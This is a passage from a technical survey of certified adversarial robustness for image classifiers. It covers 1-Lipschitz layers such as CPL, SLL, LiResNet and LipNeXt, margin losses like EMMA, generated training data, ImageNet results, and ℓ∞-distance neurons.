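The AOL networks with the best-known results had a target radius of 1, more than twice the largest radius that most other work reported. Lowering the target to 1/4 raises the small network's clean accuracy by seven points but lowers its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by almost 15 points, to 33.0%, which is about the same as the large Cayley network's 32.1%. So the 49.0% is due at least as much to the choice to favour large radii as to the layer itself.

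Whether that choice is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. Of 1,000 unaltered images, the large AOL network misclassifies 284 and BRONet-L misclassifies 190. Under attacks of up to 108/255, AOL guarantees 490 correct answers and BRONet-L guarantees 430.

### Residual steps that never enlarge a distance

The general bound on a residual block's constant adds 1 to the constant of its layer. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoided the extra 1 by subtracting a carefully chosen term instead. Their Convex Potential Layer (CPL) computes

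h(x) = x − τ · Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖²,

where σ is ReLU and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

With one input and W = 1, the formula becomes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its slope is 1 for negative inputs and −1 for positive ones, so it preserves the gradient's length everywhere except at the kink. For positive inputs, adding the term instead of subtracting it would give a slope of 3, and subtracting it with τ = 3 would give a slope of −2.

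To see why the general formula works, compare two inputs that differ by d. Each ReLU multiplies the difference it receives by some number between 0 and 1. With these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix S, the outputs differ by

(I − τWᵀSW)d.

The matrix WᵀSW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of I − τWᵀSW lie between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1. If τ is at most 2/‖W‖², they all lie between −1 and 1, so the step cannot lengthen d.

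Meunier and colleagues derived the layer from gradient descent. The term Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, and a gradient descent step on such a function never moves two points further apart if the step is short enough. They also showed that the Cayley and SOC layers correspond to two ways of turning a continuous rotation into discrete steps.

Each CPL layer computes two convolutions, one with W and one with Wᵀ. It also needs ‖W‖, which power iteration estimates by repeatedly applying W and Wᵀ to a vector until it lines up with the direction W stretches most.

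### SLL and Sandwich

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found one condition behind both AOL and CPL. Let T be a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. Then both of these layers have a constant of at most 1:

- the linear layer WT^(−1/2)x + b;
- the residual layer x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b).

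Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖W‖² turns the linear layer into spectral normalization and the residual layer into CPL (with W and Wᵀ exchanged). Using AOL's sums sᵢ as the entries instead turns the linear layer into AOL. The exponents differ because the linear layer applies W once and the residual layer applies it twice, which may be how the exponent −1 ended up in a formula for AOL.

The SDP-based Lipschitz Layer (SLL) is the residual layer with a weighted version of AOL's sums, Tᵢᵢ = ∑ⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ, where the qᵢ are learned positive numbers. SLL doesn't need power iteration, because the bound has an explicit formula. With ReLU, the qᵢ don't make the layer more expressive, although Araujo and colleagues expected them to. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) points out that multiplying each column of W by its qᵢ and adjusting the bias gives the same layer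 without them.

Araujo and colleagues reported that their largest SLL network had a clean accuracy of 73.3% and a certified accuracy of 51.3% at radius 108/255. In October 2023 they added a notice that an implementation error had made the results in their original conference paper inaccurate, so the certified figure calls for some caution.

The Sandwich layer, which Wang and Manchester introduced in 2023, places the activation between two different matrices:

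h(x) = √2 · Aᵀσ(√2 · Bx + b).

An extended Cayley transform generates A and B together so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For a single neuron with one input, A² + B² = 1, so AB is at most 1/2 and the steepest slope, 2AB, is at most 1.

For the general case, let d be the difference between two inputs and z the difference between the corresponding outputs of σ. ReLU guarantees that ‖z‖² ≤ √2 · zᵀBd, which gives

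‖√2 · Aᵀz‖² = 2‖z‖² − 2‖Bᵀz‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2 · Bᵀz‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

The convolutional Sandwich layer requires two Fourier transforms and two inverse transforms. Its gradients also nearly vanished in a small convolutional network described in the technical appendix, falling from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. *LipKernel* (2024) constructs the kernels directly, which avoids the Fourier transforms and makes inference much faster.

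### What residual ReLU networks can represent

A residual step lets ReLU networks overcome their difficulty with functions such as |x|. In CPL's formula, let W be the single row (−1, 1)/√2, with b = 0 and τ = 2. The layer then turns a pair of numbers (f, g) into

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)).

The first entry is the larger of the two numbers and the second is the smaller, so this ReLU layer is exactly MaxMin.

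Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb built on this in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proving that residual ReLU networks of this type can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof uses a theorem of Anil and colleagues, which requires two properties of a family of 1-Lipschitz functions. First, the maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family, and the layer above can compute both. Second, for any two inputs and any two output values no further apart than the inputs, some member must take those values at those inputs, and linear functions suffice for this.

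The first version of the result lets both width and depth grow. To take the maximum of two functions, the network computes them side by side from copies of the input, and two copies together are √2 times as long as the original. The theorem therefore sets no explicit limit on the first layer and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is difficult to enforce in training. A second version places linear maps with limited norms between the residual steps. It needs only a fixed width, and every layer has an explicit limit that ordinary training can enforce.

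### LiResNet and Cholesky layers

LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet, uses a simpler residual block, x + conv(x), with the activation outside it. Because the block is linear, power iteration can estimate the Lipschitz constant of the whole block, which can be smaller than the general bound of 1 plus the convolution's constant. For example, if the convolution multiplies its input by −0.5, the general bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5.

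LiResNet estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it at 1. The training loss includes these estimates to keep them small, and the certificate divides the margin by their product. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which are too low if power iteration stops too early.

LiResNet stopped improving with size at about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, although it still could not fit all of CIFAR-10's training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues suspected that small overestimates in the bounds for individual blocks compound with depth. They added eight dense layers of 2,048 neurons each near the end of the network, rather than more blocks.

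They made these layers orthogonal with the Cholesky decomposition, which finds a lower triangular matrix L such that VVᵀ = LLᵀ. The layer's matrix is W = L⁻¹V, so WWᵀ = L⁻¹VVᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. This is equivalent to taking the rows of V in order, removing from each its overlap with the earlier rows and scaling the result to length 1. For the matrix in the AOL example, the rows of W are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both singular values are 1, compared with 1 and 0.41 under AOL.

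Hu and colleagues found this about twice as fast as the Cayley transform. They apply it to I + V instead of V, so that a layer with small parameters stays close to the identity.

Their network reached 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified 78.1% of images at radius 36/255 and 53.5% at 108/255. The original LiResNet had reached 82.1% clean accuracy and certified 70.0% at 36/255. Both networks trained on generated images as well as real ones, but the newer network's generated images came from a better generator, and a classifier pre-trained on 940 million photographs had filtered out the worst fifth. The dense layers therefore account for only part of the improvement.

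### Seven layers with equal training time

It is hard to tell from published results which layer is best, because the networks differ so much. The large AOL network has 136 million parameters and the largest CPL network has 236 million, while BCOP's published result comes from a network with two million. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested AOL, CPL, SLL and four orthogonal layers in the same convolutional architecture, with the same loss function, optimizer and MaxMin activation.

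They also trained every layer for the same time (2, 10 or 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics card) instead of for the same number of passes through the data. Slower layers and larger networks processed fewer images in that time. For each layer, they trained networks in up to four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each configuration, they ran 16 random trials and kept the learning rate and weight decay that gave the highest certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on held-out training images.

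The test sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and much larger images. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours of training, for the network size that did best. The second column shows how many passes through CIFAR-10 a network with 25 million parameters completed in two hours.

| Layer | Passes in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
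|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | no result |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

CPL trained 47 times as fast as LOT at this size, but LOT came within a percentage point of it on CIFAR-10 and beat it on Tiny ImageNet. Speed mattered more when training was short. After two hours, the best CPL network led on CIFAR-10 with 61.6% to SOC's 60.3%, but SOC overtook it within ten hours. On Imagenette, a BCOP network certified only 15.6% after two hours but 80.1% after 24 hours.

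Some combinations needed too much memory to train. Cayley and LOT store matrices for every frequency, so their memory use grows with image size and the number of channels, and the largest LOT network did not fit in 80 gigabytes. BCOP was also hard to enlarge, because it stores many intermediate results while constructing its kernel. The other layers needed only a moderate multiple of an ordinary convolution's memory.

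At inference, AOL and BCOP ran as fast as ordinary convolutions. CPL and SLL perform two convolutions per layer, and Cayley was about as fast as CPL and twice as fast as LOT. SOC's repeated convolutions made it slow at inference. It lost its lead on Imagenette's larger images.

Prach and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can do this in much the same way as a skip connection. AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. The researchers suggest that alternating MaxMin with layers far from the identity makes the outputs for different images increasingly similar, which reduces the margins. SLL fits this explanation poorly, since LOT beat it on all three datasets where both have results. The experiments gave no sign that AOL, CPL or SLL had vanishing gradients,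 the problem that had motivated exact orthogonality.

They recommend CPL overall, especially for larger images. They suggest SOC when computing power is plentiful and speed is not critical, and AOL or BCOP when inference must be fast. These recommendations apply to small radii, because the comparison tuned both the loss and the training settings for 36/255 and reported no larger radius. It therefore did not test whether AOL's results at 108/255 could be repeated.

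The technical appendix also reports several failures. Some long CPL runs broke down numerically, and SLL's published code could divide by numbers close to zero. An eighth layer, ECO, was supposed to be orthogonal, but its published code produced layers with Lipschitz constants above 1. A simple test revealed the error by showing that the spread of a batch of images increased from one ECO layer to the next, which cannot happen with 1-Lipschitz layers.

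### What newer layers have changed

Exactly orthogonal layers have become more efficient since that comparison. Besides BRO, *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* describes an implementation that allows larger batches and faster training, and makes older methods competitive again. One of the paper's networks reached more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with fewer than three million parameters. Training for robustness instead reduced clean accuracy to 74%, so the trade-off seen with AOL also applies to orthogonal layers.

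The choice of layer seems to matter less in newer architectures such as BRONet, where ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants do almost as well as BRO. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers because the best choice depends on memory, available compute, architecture and target radius. They refer readers to the 2024 study for a systematic comparison, but that study predates BRO and did not test Cholesky layers.

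## LipNeXt and ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet

A 1-Lipschitz layer limits how fast the class scores can change, but how large the margins are depends on the loss function, the training data and the size of the network. Improvements in all three extended deterministic ℓ2 certificates from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

### Training for large margins

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. An ordinary network can bring p close to 1 by multiplying all its scores by a large number. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the scale of the scores in the loss matters.

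The loss that Prach and Lampert used for AOL controls this scale with a temperature t, and sets a target with an offset m. In the notation of Brau and colleagues, it is

−t · log softmax((F(x) − m·e_y) / t)_y,

where e_y is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a typical offset is √2·ε. The correct class then has to lead by enough to certify a radius of ε before the loss treats it as ahead.

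Suppose the correct class scores 0.7, its only rival scores 0.1 and the target radius is 0.25. The offset is 0.354, which leaves a lead of 0.246. With t = 0.25, p is 0.73 and the loss still falls at a rate of 0.27 per unit of extra margin. With t = 0.05, p is 0.993 and the rate is only 0.007, so this image has little further effect on training. Training at a higher temperature keeps increasing margins beyond the target, which raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the scores by a temperature is equivalent to dividing the Lipschitz constant by it. A 1-Lipschitz network with a temperature of 0.05 therefore trains like a 20-Lipschitz network with a temperature of 1.

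The loss alone can determine whether a network is accurate or certifiable. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant. With the constant at 0, the loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, so tiny margins are enough. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but certified 0.0% of images at radius 36/255. With the constant at 0.1, clean accuracy was 76.8% and certified accuracy 61.7%, and no setting did well on both.

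### GloRo's extra class and EMMA

GloRo, short for "globally robust", makes certification part of the classification task. Klas Leino and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and LiResNet builds on it. If j is the predicted class, the network computes a score for one additional class, ⊥, which stands for "uncertified":

f_⊥(x) = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + ε·K_ji over all rivals i.

K_ji is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores of classes j and i. If class j scores at least f_⊥, no other class can score higher within distance ε of the input, so the network certifies the prediction. Otherwise it abstains by returning ⊥. With scores of 0.7 and 0.1 and K = √2, f_⊥ is 0.454 for ε = 0.25, so the network certifies its prediction. For ε = 0.5, f_⊥ is 0.807, so the network abstains.

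The cross-entropy loss used in training includes ⊥ as a class. This loss falls when the margin grows or the Lipschitz constants shrink. A larger ε puts more weight on certified accuracy relative to clean accuracy.

Hu, Zou and colleagues found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) that this becomes inefficient with many classes. Only the closest rival class sets f_⊥, so each training step mainly improves one margin, and another rival may then become the closest. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

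Their Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA) loss handles all rivals at once. It adds ε̃ᵢ·K_yi to the score of each rival i, where ε̃ᵢ is the radius already certified against that rival, but never less than 0 or more than ε. There are three cases:

- If the rival is ahead of the correct class, nothing is added, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.
- If the rival is behind but could catch up within ε, the addition brings it exactly level with the correct class.
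- If the rival could not catch up within ε, its score rises by the full ε·K_yi and stays below that of the correct class.

For example, let the correct class score 0.7 and two rivals 0.5 and 0.1, with K = √2 and ε = 0.25. EMMA raises the rivals to 0.7 and 0.454. A fixed offset would have raised the first rival to 0.854, well above the correct class. EMMA therefore penalises images less when the network classifies them correctly but cannot yet certify them, so training can establish correct predictions first and extend their radii afterwards. The software must treat ε̃ᵢ as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise a rival's own score would cancel out when EMMA raises it to the correct class's score.

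Replacing an earlier GloRo loss with EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The gain grew with the number of classes, as the explanation predicts.

### Logit annealing

Singla and colleagues had tried another approach, which adds a reward proportional to the margin of every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues argue that large margins on every image are out of reach, because a small Lipschitz constant limits how well a network can fit its training data. Their logit annealing loss reduces the weight of images that already have large margins:

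−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p includes an offset and a temperature T as before. With β = 2, for instance, the extra factor is 0.25 for an image with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for one with p = 0.9.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward and 0.284 with annealing. The radii varied more with the margin reward (variance 0.100) than with annealing (0.080).

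The effect of annealing on the trade-off varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, annealing slightly improved the large BRONet's results except at 108/255, where it lowered certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it improved LiResNet on every measure, with gains ranging from 0.5 points in clean accuracy to 1.8 points in certified accuracy at 108/255.

### What generated images add

Extra training images have helped more than any of these losses. Researchers generate them with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. They train it on the same training set as the classifier, so they need no new photographs. In LiResNet's first tests, generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about three points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

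Hu and colleagues gained much more from generated images in their network with Cholesky layers by using a better generator and changing the mix of images in each training batch.

| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

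The classifier did much better when trained only on generated images than when trained only on real photographs. Filtering out the worst generated images added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

With generated data, the choice of layer matters little. In Lai and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies of all seven layers at 36/255, including Cholesky (76.6%) and SLL (76.8%), were within two points of each other, while generated images added almost nine points to Hu and colleagues' network.

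### Too little data or too little capacity?

Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify. In their view, a Lipschitz-limited network uses much of its capacity on outliers and borderline photographs, and adding easy images leaves more of it for a robust decision boundary.

Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy is currently limited less by network capacity than by the amount of training data. After 3,000 epochs of training without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network certified almost all of CIFAR-10's training images at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. When they trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same total computation, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. More computation on the same data helped less and less.

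They also proved that robust classification can require far more data than ordinary classification. In their constructed example, each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, plus a last coordinate that is tiny but has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the last coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the others, which determine the label through an arbitrary table with one entry for every combination of signs. If the training set covers only a small part of the table, the classifier can do little better than guess on the rest.

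CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only about 9%, no better than chance.

The five-point rule does not hold indefinitely. Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real ones is more than four doublings, which would predict a gain of over 20 points, but the Cholesky network gained nine. Prach and Lampert found that the benefit of generated images faded when they did not enlarge the network, and suggest that the images' lower quality may also contribute. Capacity therefore becomes a limit once there is more data, which is a reason to build much larger 1-Lipschitz networks.

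### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, makes such networks practical to train. Earlier orthogonal layers store unconstrained parameters, convert them into an orthogonal matrix at every training step, and pass gradients back through the conversion. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X directly and updates it only in ways that keep it orthogonal.

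Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Subtracting a multiple of G from X would generally destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt instead keeps the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG and multiplies X by an exponential:

A = −η · ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), X ← X · exp(A),

where η is the learning rate. As in SOC, the exponential is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal too. Here it only has to represent one small step instead of a whole layer, so a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 if the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. It adds a third power of A for sizes up to 0.25 and a fourth for sizes up to 1, and computes the full exponential beyond that.

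For a rotation of the plane by 0.01 radians, using only I + A would lengthen every vector by a factor of 1.00005, so vectors would be 5% too long after 1,000 such steps. Including A²/2 reduces the total error to about one part in a million.

Even small errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch LipNeXt replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and keeps UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. It also adapts Lookahead, a technique that every few steps moves the weights to the midpoint of their current and earlier values. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would not give an orthogonal one, so LipNeXt adds up the matrices A since the last such move, halves the sum and applies its exponential to the earlier X. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the projection lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and leaving out Lookahead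 lowered it to 72.4%.

The published pseudocode contains an error. It applies the Adam optimizer to the projected gradient, XA in the notation above, and exponentiates the result. The resulting matrix is generally not skew-symmetric, so its exponential is generally not orthogonal. A correct implementation applies Adam to the skew-symmetric matrix instead.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

These updates work for square matrices, but Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at every pixel. A sixteenth of the channels then shift one pixel to the left, and equal shares shift right, up and down, while the remaining three-quarters stay in place. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Finally, Rᵀ undoes the mixing.

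Every step preserves length, so the block does too, much like BCOP's building block. One shift reaches only adjacent pixels, but stacking blocks extends that range.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with their theorem that a distance-preserving single-channel kernel has only one nonzero entry. Their proof wrongly assumes that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality. The theorem is false for very small images. For example, the kernel with rows (½, ½) and (½, −½) preserves all distances on a 2 by 2 image.

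The claim is true for a k by k kernel if the image measures at least 2k − 1 pixels on each side, so 5 by 5 pixels is enough for a 3 by 3 kernel. A convolution that preserves distances must turn single bright pixels at different positions into perpendicular outputs, so its kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel had two or more nonzero entries, a copy could be shifted so that its first nonzero entry, reading row by row, lay on the original's last. No other nonzero entries would overlap, so the dot product would be the product of these two entries, which is not zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero entry. The mistake does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which only require that shifts preserve distances.

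Certified accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of channels shifted. Without shifts, it falls from 73.2% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, because information cannot move between pixels. Shifting every channel gives 67.4%, perhaps because the network loses information about where features were. LipNeXt also adds a learned number to each pixel position, which encodes location without changing the distance between two inputs. This raised certified accuracy by about one percentage point.

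### Activation and pooling

After the shift, each block applies a second orthogonal matrix, a bias and an activation called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Like MaxMin, β-Abs preserves gradient length, and MaxMin is β-Abs with β = ½ between two rotations. For example, the first rotation turns the pair (3, 5) into (−2, 8)/√2, the absolute value makes it (2, 8)/√2, and rotating back gives (5, 3). LipNeXt uses β = 0.75, although the choice has little effect. Certified accuracy was 72.7% with MaxMin, 73.2% with β = 0.75 and 72.5% with β = 1.

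Before the final classification layer, LipNeXt reduces each channel to one number by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values. This ℓ2 pooling preserves the overall ℓ2 norm of the features and never increases the distance between two inputs. Averaging over an 8 by 8 grid would have a Lipschitz constant of only 1/8, which would shrink the margins.

### Results on CIFAR-10

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
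|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

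At about the same size, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 at 108/255. Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger improves clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowers certified accuracy by 2.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues report that certified accuracy dropped as they enlarged it further. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which agrees with Prach and Lampert's findings. With generated images, the largest network does best at every radius, though its lead over BRONet shrinks from 3.4 points at 36/255 to 1.3 at 108/255.

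### Results on ImageNet

In 2023, LiResNet produced the first deterministic ℓ2 results on ImageNet, which Levine and Feizi had named as an open problem a year earlier. DSSN had already provided deterministic ℓ1 guarantees on ImageNet, although Hu and colleagues describe LiResNet's guarantees as the first deterministic ones of any kind on that dataset. LiResNet ran certification on all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute, whereas DSSN used a sample of 500.

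| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet when neither uses generated images. Its lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet uses two million generated images, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies slightly less than BRONet with generated images. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at nearly five points. Generated images added three points to BRONet's certified accuracy and might also help LipNeXt, but Hu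 and colleagues report no such run on ImageNet. As of December 2026, 41.2% appears to be the highest published deterministic result at this radius.

BRONet improved on LiResNet in several small steps. A retrained LiResNet certified 35.3%, and logit annealing added 1.3 points, ℓ2 pooling 0.5 and the BRO layers another 0.5.

At a radius of 1, a common choice in work on randomized smoothing, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and certifies 22.4% of images. LiResNet reaches 18.8% and 14.2%. The eight-point gain in certified accuracy is large, but LiResNet is the only competitor compared at this radius and is a far smaller network. Hu and colleagues also trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii 36/255 and 1, because they set the largest radius in the EMMA loss to 1.5 times the test radius. Clean accuracy is 16 points lower when training for radius 1 than for 36/255.

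The number of classes accounts for some of the difficulty. On 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes, the one-billion-parameter network certifies 30.0% of images at radius 1, compared with 21.1% on all 1,000. ImageNet also contains mislabelled photographs and many that show several objects, which makes it harder to choose one label robustly.

### Scaling and training time

Hu and colleagues used the 400-class subset to measure how accuracy grows with network size. The table shows networks with 32 blocks and different numbers of channels, trained for radius 1. Each block has two square matrices, so the parameter count grows with the square of the number of channels.

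| Channels | Parameters (approx.) | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the number of parameters adds just under two points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off in this range. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters adds 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255.

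The evidence on depth is less clear. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rises from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then falls to 26.8% with 128. But a second comparison, of networks with a billion parameters each, gives 28.9% for the same network of 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. If the higher figure is correct, accuracy keeps rising up to 128 blocks. Among the billion-parameter networks, the one with 32 blocks did best, though the results for 8 to 128 blocks are all within 1.4 points of each other.

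LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards, it takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch with one billion parameters and 17.8 with two billion, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes and LiResNet 5.3. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflows in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently. Low precision is a concern, however, because the certificate assumes that the stored matrices are orthogonal.

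LipNeXt borrows its overall plan from recent vision networks, including transformers, but leaves out attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of an image influences the others in a transformer. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Modified versions have one, but in October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

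## Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

On CIFAR-10, even an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of less than two brightness levels per pixel value. A more direct ℓ∞ certificate requires a network that is 1-Lipschitz in that norm.

For a linear layer, that means the absolute values of the weights in each row can add up to at most 1. Anil and colleagues combined such layers with sorting activations, but even on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, their network had a clean accuracy of 97.0% and certified only 2.0% of the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the linear layers and certified more than 92%.

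### A neuron that measures distance

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies an activation. An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest difference between an input and the corresponding weight, plus a bias:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

It needs no activation, because it is already nonlinear.

The neuron is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. The distance from x to w is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to w, and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The two outputs therefore differ by at most ‖x − x′‖∞.

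In a layer of ℓ∞-distance neurons, no output changes by more than the ℓ∞ size of the change in the input. The ℓ∞ size of the change in the whole layer's output is the largest of these individual changes, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, whatever its weights and however many neurons it has. A network of stacked layers is also 1-Lipschitz, because the layers' constants multiply and each is 1. A prediction with margin M therefore has a certified ℓ∞ radius of M/2.

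For a neuron with weights (0.2, 0.9) and no bias, the input (0.5, 0.4) gives differences of 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is 0.5, the larger of the two. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. It reaches 0.6 when the second input falls to 0.3, and 0.4 when the second input rises to 0.5.

Suppose this neuron represents class A and a second neuron, with weights (0.6, 0.3), represents class B. The second neuron outputs 0.1 for the same input. A small distance means a close match, so Zhang and colleagues use the negative outputs as class scores. Class B scores −0.1 and class A scores −0.5, a margin of 0.4, which gives a certified radius of 0.2. The radius is exact in this case, because moving the input a distance of 0.2 to (0.3, 0.6) puts it 0.3 away from both sets of weights and produces a tie.

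### Why ℓ2 distances do not work

A single neuron that computes an ℓ2 distance is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, by the same triangle inequality, but a layer of them is not. If two such neurons both have weights (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 0) to (2, 0) raises both outputs from 1 to 2. The input moves by 1 in ℓ2, while the pair of outputs moves by √2.

Zhang and colleagues use layers of 5,120 neurons, for which the factor can reach √5,120, or about 72. Five such layers could multiply a distance by almost two billion. Dividing each layer's outputs by 72 would restore the limit, but a change that affected only one neuron would shrink to 1/72 of its size at every layer.

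The ℓ∞ norm avoids this problem because repeating an entry of a vector does not increase the vector's ℓ∞ norm. Networks of ℓ1-distance neurons also lack the guarantee. One of these, AdderNet, uses ℓ1 distances to save computation by avoiding multiplications, and has no certificate.

### What distance networks can represent

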